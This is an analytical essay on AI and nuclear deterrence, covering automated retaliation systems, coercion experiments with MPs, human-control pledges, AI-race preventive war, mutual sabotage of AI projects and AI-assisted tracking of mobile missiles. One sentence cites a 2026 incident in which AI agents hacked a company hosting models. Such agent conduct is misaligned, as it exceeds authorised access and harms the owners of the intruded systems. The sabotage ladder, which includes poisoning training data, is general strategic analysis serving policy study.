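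An AI-based successor might weigh more evidence, such as the number of explosions or the tracks of incoming missiles. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that machine-learning systems are particularly opaque, which could lead to errors that a rule-based system would avoid. Testing doesn't always catch faults in automated systems, even in commercial aviation, where there is far more experience to draw on. Automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, after the airliner had entered service.

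Hackers could feed the system false evidence to start a war between their enemies, or disable it before a first strike. Keeping it off the internet would not be enough to protect it, since the Stuxnet attack reached an Iranian nuclear plant whose computers had no outside connection. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many of the players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command network used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such access launched a nuclear attack. A dead hand may therefore make a nuclear attack more likely if the enemy believes he can disable it.

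Moscow did not advertise Perimeter during the Cold War. A secret system can give its owner's leaders the confidence to wait out an alarm, but it cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets' automatic doomsday machine deters nobody because they haven't yet announced it. Publishing the details would help deterrence but would also show hackers and military planners what to attack.

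Finally, a government with a fully automatic system cannot choose to hold back once deterrence has failed. Retaliation would not undo the attack, and a surviving leader might discover that the first missile was an accident or accept a ceasefire to save the cities still standing. An override would preserve that choice, but an enemy who knew about it could hope that someone would use it.

### Using the same device for coercion

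A system that retaliates automatically for a nuclear attack could also respond to other events, such as NATO aircraft defending an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz are interested in this possibility. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear coercion cite this as a failure. Using statistics and case studies, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do anything beyond defending themselves.

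Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still swerve. Leaders can do something similar by making public threats, putting missiles on high alert or delegating authority to officers, but a human must still decide to launch. Automation can remove most of that choice. A computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", according to the political scientist Dan Reiter.

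Automated threats complicate the hopeful argument about bargaining. If the target gives way, there is no war, but the aggressor keeps what it took and has an incentive to use the method again. If both sides automate their threats, neither can back down.

A threat doesn't have to be very believable to work. Suppose a government values defending its ally at 10 units and expects a nuclear strike to cost it 50. It should resist as long as it puts the chance of a strike below 20 per cent (10/50). Suppose also that automation adds 12 percentage points to everyone's estimate. A minister who started at 15 per cent moves to 27 and gives way. A minister who started at 5 still resists, and one who started at 40 would have given way to a threat under human control as well. So automation changes the decision only of people who started between 8 and 20 per cent.

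### The experiments on the British public and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments using a hypothetical crisis set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he keeps the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

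The first experiment used 800 members of the British public, about 400 for each version. The second left out the sentence that gave the final decision to a computer rather than Putin, because a real system might include an override. For the third, the polling company YouGov recruited 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use, automated threat compared with human-controlled | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
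|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | no significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | about 9 points lower | no significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

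Most people's positions did not depend on who controlled the weapon. In the first experiment, support for defying Putin ranged from 42 to 47 per cent across the versions. A nine-point difference among the 117 MPs is a net shift of ten or eleven people. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a summary of the *Autopilot* article, reports that Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect moderate.

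The 9-point figure also comes from collapsing a seven-point scale into support or no support. On the full scale, automation shifted MPs' answers by 0.18 points, while moving from a vague warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control shifted them by 0.39 points. Making the threat explicit seems to have had more effect than automating it.

The results for MPs also fit the theory badly. The theory predicted that automation would make them back down because a Russian strike would seem more likely, but their estimates of that likelihood barely changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that an unprecedented threat would have given them a better excuse for retreating. The experiment did not test either explanation, and with so few respondents it is hard to rule out chance.

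The scenario also removes a major obstacle by telling respondents that the system is definitely on. A real government would have to prove that its system was on, perhaps with a demonstration. Governments without such a system would have a reason to claim they had one, which should make every claim less believable. But a target that only suspects the claim is true might still back down.

The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that automation could make nuclear blackmail more effective, though probably not by much. A leader would have to weigh that advantage against losing control of his arsenal, a risk Horowitz expects insecure nuclear states to accept more readily.

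### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, and Russia has not. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon committed to having humans take part in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment the same year.

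In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the White House's senior arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. He counts that as a success but wouldn't call it an agreement. The shared sentence was much simpler than the American pledge.

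That understanding seems to have survived the change of president. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast in July 2026 knew of no move by Donald Trump to rescind it. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, after reports that their governments wanted a joint commitment to human control. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

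The following day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had separately agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their agreement covers more than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is no more precise. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions", but it is unclear which actions count as major.

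Perimeter shows how much the wording matters. If the officer in the bunker was free to refuse, a human controlled the decision to launch, and the system might well satisfy the 2024 statement. It would not satisfy the American pledge, which refers to decisions by the president. The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has proposed that Washington and Beijing agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that without one, the two could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

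The pledges are also vague about what happens before the decision to launch. Chris McGuire, a former American official who proposed the US commitment in 2021, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that it was never a ban on AI in the nuclear command network. He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning. The head of the US command responsible for nuclear forces said in March 2026 that it already uses AI to analyse large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes those remarks in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He fears that the speed of such systems will weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. A president with a few minutes to act could keep formal control of the launch while relying on software for the evidence of an attack and the list of possible responses.

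## The AI race and the incentive to attack early

Two governments with full control of their weapons and the same accurate forecast can still go to war if both expect one of them to grow much stronger. The rising state could promise to be moderate later, but nobody could hold it to that promise. A war started to stop a rival's rise is called a preventive war. Fearon explains it as a commitment problem and stresses that the declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

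### A worked example

Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining. They dispute a prize that yields 100 in each of ten periods, or 1,000 in all. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now. After the first period its chance falls to 10 per cent and stays there. War reduces B's payoff by 20.

If B fights now, it expects 580 (60 per cent of 1,000, less 20). If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. The remaining nine periods are worth 900, but a war over them would be worth only 70 to B (10 per cent of 900, less 20), so A will offer B only 70. Waiting is therefore worth at most 170 to B, so B attacks now.

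If war also costs A 20, A expects 380 from fighting now, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 600 and A 400. But A would have to hand over most of B's share after the balance of power had shifted, when B could no longer force it to.

The example takes two assumptions from Fearon's model. The first is that war settles the division for all remaining periods. If war settled the division for only the first two periods and A's advantage then returned, B would expect 160 from fighting and would rather wait. So a strike that only delays a rival may not be worthwhile.

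The second assumption is that A, once stronger, offers B only what B could get by fighting. Powell (2006) works out the most that A could credibly promise, which is everything except what A could get by fighting. Here A could get 790 of the last 900, which leaves 110 for B. That raises the value of waiting to 210, still far below 580.

The speed of the shift in power matters more than A's generosity. Suppose B's chance fell by 4 points a period, reaching 24 per cent in the last. B could take the 100 in the first period and still have a war worth 484 in the second, a total of 584, so it would have no reason to fight now. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

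Raising the cost of war does little to deter B from attacking early, because B would bear the same cost if it fought later. In the example, B prefers to wait only if war costs it more than 500, half the value of the entire prize. A nuclear war could easily cost that much.

Better forecasting makes an early attack more likely. If B wrongly believed that its chance of winning would stay at 60 per cent, it would value a later war at 520 and have no reason to attack early. An accurate forecast that its chance would fall would give it one.

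### How often power shifts that fast

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's own example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have hurt Germany without attacking anyone, by pushing harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but no one would have believed it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

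In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call such large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". If AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, rivals will have time to adjust and we will learn little from the example.

The argument that AI is different is that feedback could turn a small lead into a large one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how better AI systems could speed up research into still better ones, and into weapons, until the states behind cannot catch up. The danger of the race depends largely on whether this happens, and on whether governments expect it to.

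### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose building a stable peace on rival states' desire to stop each other from developing superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state close to developing it endangers its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, or put everyone at risk if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

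The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable cooling systems and power plants.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or their power supply.
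5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. They expect stability because attack is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. If any rival can wreck the project, a government has little reason to start it.

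On this account, the standoff doesn't need a treaty, but governments must recognise the position they are in. To maintain it, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. They intend the standoff to provide time for verification, not to last for decades.

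In the worked example, sabotage could let B keep its 60 per cent without a war. B could try it first and fight only if it failed. That makes war less likely, provided B can tell in time whether the sabotage worked and A does not retaliate.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

B also has to know how far A has got, and satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are computing. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, partly supports them. It predicts that China will be able to follow technical progress inside American projects, but notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore follow that progress closely and still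 not be alarmed by it until too late.

States would also find it hard to decide when to act, because an AI system that improves month by month crosses no line as obvious as a nuclear attack. The ladder sorts attacks by severity but does not define which projects would justify them, and Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, which could separate ordinary consumer services from dangerous projects. Inspections would help, but a rival could still gain ground gradually. In the example with a 4-point decline, no single step is worth a war, yet B ends up with a 24 per cent chance.

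Sabotage of an AI project can be hard to tell from an accident. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it helps saboteurs hide. But sabotage does not deter a developer who mistakes it for a bug, and a developer may blame an enemy for a real bug. AI systems can also break into computers without any government's orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A similar intrusion into a Chinese laboratory would look much like American sabotage.

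The best reply is that developers can be deterred by knowing what their rivals can do, even if they can't trace every failure. A victim who isn't sure of the culprit also has less reason to retaliate. This reply works for small acts of secret sabotage, but it is hard to reconcile with the proposal's requirement that no attack be open to misreading.

Retaliation is the most serious problem, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by investing in cyberattacks, so that states don't need to use missiles, and by keeping data centres away from cities. Remote sites would save lives in the first strike, but the victim would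 still have reasons to strike back.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because a state that relies on MAIM may have to attack first, in peacetime, based on a guess about what its rival's computers will be able to do. A nuclear power can threaten retaliation and, if the threat works, do nothing. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to basing stability on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

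### Whether a race makes war more likely

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the risk of war, mostly for reasons other than preventive attack. A race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make rivals more likely to disagree about who would win. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces. Competition would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

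They are less sure about preventive war itself. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligent machine may dismiss it as science fiction, and destroying a rival's programme may be impossible. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

They are less certain about the technology than about the race, and find it very hard to predict how AI at or above human level would affect international relations. It could, for instance, ease scarcity or upset the balance of power. A race can therefore be dangerous even if the technology it produces would eventually make war rarer.

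*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) collects papers that differ over whether the greater danger lies in the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or in the uncertain period before it arrives. AGI would match humans across most cognitive tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could strengthen stability, while Miles Brundage thinks unrestrained competition invites disaster. Kreps's position has some appeal if uncertainty frightens governments, but in the worked example a faster shift makes compensation impossible.

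Fearon, who also contributed to the volume, doubts that AI would transform the balance of power so completely. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear states could protect their ability to retaliate by taking countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, B's chance of defending its vital interests never falls to 10 per cent, and the main reason for preventive war disappears. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of losing the ability to retaliate could still make a state quick to attack.

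Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as actual capabilities. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI sees a dilemma in these findings for anyone who advises governments, because the risk of war rises if leaders believe AI will be powerful, but keeping them ignorant isn't safe either.

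States' beliefs also determine whether they race at all. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model the usual case for racing as a game. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They argue that this overstates the gains, because racing raises a state's risk of war and of losing control of its own AI. If those dangers cut the lone racer's 4 to, say, 2.5, each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same, but would still race if it expected the other to race.

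Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the competition as a series of moves between the two countries. Such models help identify which expectations keep the peace, but not which ones the governments hold.

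### Making promises credible

In the worked example, B would stay at peace only if A guaranteed it at least 480 of the 900 at stake after the first period, or kept B's chance of winning above about 56 per cent. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength, since this may save it from attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Access to a rival's best models or limits on computing power could serve the same purpose for AI.

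The simplest remedy is verification. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inspector could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was building a dangerous model. Inspection would help only while B was still strong enough to respond to a broken promise.

Aarne and Petrie examine a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, that could certify what the chip had done and block forbidden uses. The processor would keep blocking banned training jobs after the balance of power had shifted, which brings the proposal much closer to the binding promise missing from Fearon's model.

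The difficulty is choosing what to guarantee. A cap on the size of models or the computing power used to train them is relatively easy to enforce, but better algorithms would still let a state get more from the same chips. States could share their leading models in sealed form, so that the recipient could use them privately and the owner could not take them back. Or each bloc could hold a veto by controlling a licence that the other's chips need to run. Aarne and Petrie compare this veto to a less explosive version of MAIM. The veto would preserve B's leverage even as A grew, but a state planning an attack might begin by switching off its enemy's chips.

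Leading states would prefer to make a narrower promise, such as not building weapons that threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. This would leave the original commitment problem in place. Lagging states have reason to refuse, because they may be too far behind to object by the time someone invents a weapon that the agreement does not cover.

Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One solution is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. This would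 give some protection against a secret programme that needs many chips, but little against the theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised device may be enough. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, so controls on chips may only delay it.

Sharing the benefits of AI could reduce the need for such controls. Suppose AI made each of the last nine periods worth 600 instead of 100, but a war now would prevent that growth. A later war would then be worth 520 to B even with a 10 per cent chance of winning, so A would have to offer B at least that much. Waiting would be worth up to 620 to B, and it would no longer want to fight. B would want to fight again if the winner of a war today could also have the growth. The result also fails if A's advantage leaves B no chance of winning a later war,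 because B's share would then depend on A's goodwill.

A state can benefit from sharing safety methods with a rival. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues likewise want states to publish methods for keeping AI under control. This would ease the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, but not the fear that the rival will keep control and use it.

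A declining state can also protect itself without relying on anyone's promise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become better able to withstand whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries develop, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the example, such resilience limits how far B's chance of winning falls. If AI also brought the sixfold growth, and war would prevent it, B would do at least as well by waiting as long as its chance of winning stayed at or above about 9 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without the growth.

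## Finding mobile missiles and submarines

A country can tolerate a rival growing stronger if its own nuclear weapons would survive an attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, argued that the power a lead in AI brings will depend on whether this deterrent works. While it does, even a state with far better technology must hold back for fear of retaliation, but if AI undermined it, that state could coerce its rivals almost at will.

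States protect nuclear missiles by putting them in reinforced silos, by hiding them, or by building so many that an attacker is bound to miss some. Silos are easy to find because they don't move. The hidden missiles are carried by large trucks or submarines, and an attacker has to search enormous amounts of data for faint traces of them. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, quotes Robert Work's remark that AI allows you to "find the needle in the haystack".

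### From sensor to strike

Destroying a hidden launcher takes six steps. Machine learning mainly speeds up fusing, classifying and tracking, which consist of interpreting data.

| Step | What it involves | What machine learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, drones, ground sensors and underwater microphones collect images and signals | Little: coverage depends on the number of sensors and how long they last |
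| Fusing | Analysts or software combine data from different sensors | Much faster |
| Classifying | Analysts or software decide whether an object is a launcher, a decoy or an ordinary truck | Much faster, though decoys can still fool it |
| Tracking | Sensors follow the launcher as it moves | Better predictions of its route, but new sightings are still necessary |
| Passing coordinates | The launcher's position reaches the unit that will attack it | Little: this depends on communications, which are especially poor under water |
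| Striking | A missile or aircraft travels to the target | Little: the weapon's speed sets the delay |

The middle steps went badly in the 1991 Gulf War. American-led forces carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers over 43 days. According to Loss, aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers and special forces claimed about 20 more, but the official survey could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. The aircraft seem to have hit mostly decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on radar and infrared. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States assigned 15 intelligence agencies and commands to map likely launch areas.

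Better classification would not have solved the whole problem, because Iraqi crews drove away after firing. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 7 kilometres in the ten minutes a missile might take to arrive from a submarine offshore. By then the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. A nuclear explosion destroys trucks over a wide area, so the attacker doesn't need an exact position, but might need several warheads to cover everywhere the truck could be. Otherwise the attacker has to keep the truck in view and redirect the missile in flight.

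### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A strike fails if any of the six steps fails. If each step works 98 per cent of the time, all six work 89 per cent of the time (0.98^6). If machine learning made fusing, classifying and tracking perfect, the chance of destroying a launcher would rise only to 94 per cent, because the other three steps would fail as often as before.

Suppose the enemy has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. Five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5 per cent (0.9^50). At 99 per cent each, the average number of survivors falls to 0.5, but the chance of destroying them all is still only about 60 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one. Loss sees this uncertainty as the main obstacle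 to disarming strikes, since even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage.

The assumption that each launcher is found or missed independently is doubtful when the same software looks for all of them. A system might have a 90 per cent chance of finding all 50 and a 10 per cent chance of finding none. Five launchers would still survive on average, but the chance of destroying them all would be 90 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. The attacker would also run a 10 per cent risk that all 50 would be left to retaliate. Pessimists worry that optimised systems trade small failures for a large one in this way.

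A new kind of camouflage or a hacked data link could cause such a failure. Distribution shift could too, because the attacker would have trained its software mostly on peacetime movements, and crews would move differently if they expected an attack.

The attacker would also be unsure of its success rate against each launcher. If its planners thought 90 and 99 per cent equally likely, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of destroying all 50 launchers. They might also have miscounted. If the enemy had 52 launchers, destroying the 50 they knew about would leave two.

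Missile defence could stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts 44 interceptors in the current American defence, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If five launchers survived and each fired one missile with one warhead, the defence could fire eight interceptors at each missile. If the interceptors failed independently, it would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five. But decoys or a shared design fault could make several interceptors miss together, and a single undetected submarine could fire far more than five warheads.

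### The case that hiding is becoming harder

The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable predates the current AI boom. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They summarised the argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Better navigation and guidance raised the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017.

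They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. If warheads failed independently, firing two at each silo would leave two silos intact on average. Firing four at each would give a 98 per cent chance of destroying them all, but would take 800 warheads. Leitenberg (2026) lists several constraints on such attacks, including unreliable missiles, aiming bias and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables the next. Bias matters particularly because an error that affects every missile in the same way does not average out.

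The Belfer Center brief is more cautious about hidden weapons. It says finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, but radar satellites, drones and ground sensors now collect many more kinds of signal than in 1991, and computers process them faster. Submarines can also be tracked, and during some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, also finds that the United States and others are becoming better able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

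The newer argument is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, contends that disarming strikes have been impractical because the necessary equipment is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the contest. By the mid-2030s, he expects AI to automate much of the work of designing and producing military hardware. The leading country could then afford several enormous projects at once:

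- radar satellites to spot mobile launchers and the wakes of moving submarines
- laser satellites to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface
- underwater drones to follow submarines once a satellite has found them
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop surviving missiles

More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, making such a strike easier for leaders to contemplate. In his longer analysis, he estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival.

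His forecast of costs is the weakest part of the argument. He expects AI to cut them tenfold, but in his example the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would require much cheaper production as well as cheaper research and administration. Research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending at two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, so eliminating both would cut total costs by a factor of two or three. He replies that components are expensive partly because their makers also pay for design and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. This is a reasonable point, but testing also takes time, and Pimpale accepts that the speed of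 physical experiments will eventually limit how much AI can accelerate research.

### Seawater, delay and deception

Following a submarine is much harder than detecting it briefly. Pimpale himself says that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, that lasers need clear weather, and that only underwater drones could keep a submarine under constant watch. Horowitz doubts that they could. Drones have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but their small size limits the power they can carry, and a submarine's position is hard to send through water quickly enough for anyone to act on it.

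Some submarines have to pass through narrow waters where an enemy could place sensors in advance. For example, sensors between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn of submarines entering or leaving the Atlantic. But Horowitz points out that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would require a very large number of sensors. Such a network would depend on advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

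On land, he adds, the attacker would have to track launchers across a whole country at the same time and keep sending updated positions to the weapons on their way. Destroying the launchers one after another would give the remaining crews plenty of warning. The defender can also make each launcher harder to find. The Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea’s Missile Program and What Comes Next* reports that North Korea constantly moves its missiles in and out of caves, tunnels and warehouses.

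AI can also help states hide these weapons. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that states can use AI to deceive each other's sensors and analysts, so it may increase uncertainty in war. Software could, for instance, plan routes that avoid satellites, generate false radio traffic or design decoys that a rival's classifier mistakes for launchers. If a state mixes 50 launchers with 450 decoys that its enemy can't tell from the real ones, an attack on 100 of the 500 objects will hit only ten launchers on average.

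Good decoys are difficult to make, because they have to look right on radar, in infrared and in ordinary photographs, and move and communicate like real launchers. More types of sensor make this harder. But the hider has an advantage because only a few of its launchers need to survive, so the seeker must be nearly certain about every object. The seeker may not learn that its software misidentified a decoy until after attacking.

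The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that, with much more advanced AI, a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but without enough certainty of success. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term. They are less confident about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

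### The fear of being attacked first

A government that expects war anyway might attack an enemy's nuclear forces even if five launchers would survive, because five warheads would do less damage than 50. Loss warns that AI could provide this "good enough" ability to destroy nuclear forces, even if it never makes a perfect strike possible.

Glenn Kent and David Thaler proposed a way to analyse this temptation in a 1989 report for RAND. Their measure, first-strike stability, compares what each side would lose by attacking first with what it would lose by attacking second. Loss explains that the measure covers only the two sides' forces and how they deploy them, not the psychology that also affects crisis stability.

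Suppose B has 50 missiles with one warhead each, and A can destroy 90 per cent of them. If A attacks first, five warheads hit it in return. If A waits and B attacks, all 50 hit it. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will attack. A then expects to be hit by an average of 50q warheads if it waits and by five if it attacks, so attacking looks better once q exceeds 10 per cent (5/50). That threshold would rise to 50 per cent if A could destroy only half of B's missiles, and fall to 1 per cent if A could destroy 99 per cent of them.

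Better tracking therefore makes an attack tempting at a lower level of suspicion, long before it offers a good chance of disarming the other side. This calculation assumes that 50 warheads are ten times as bad as five. Most leaders would probably see the loss of their first five cities as much more than a tenth as bad as the loss of 50. If five warheads were half as bad as 50, A would need to think it was more likely than not to be attacked before it struck first. Optimists in the debate that NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes rely on a similar point when they argue that even a vulnerable arsenal can deter.

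The reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described can raise suspicion above such a threshold. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar, and each may shoot because he expects the other to.

In the example, suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B will attack out of ambition. That is below A's 10 per cent threshold, so A waits. A then realises that B may mistake A's military precautions for preparations to attack. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an otherwise peaceful B will strike out of fear, the total chance of attack is 14.5 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1). Attacking first now looks better to A, although B's ambitions haven't changed. B can follow the same reasoning and has more cause to be afraid. If A could destroy only half of B's missiles, its threshold would be 50 per cent and the same fears would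 not lead it to attack.

Both sides are caught in this trap only if each can reduce its losses by attacking first. If A's submarines are safe, B gains no protection by starting a war, because it will suffer the same retaliation whether it attacks first or second. B is more likely to spread out its launchers, adopt launch on warning or give field commanders authority to fire. These measures make its forces harder to disarm but increase the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

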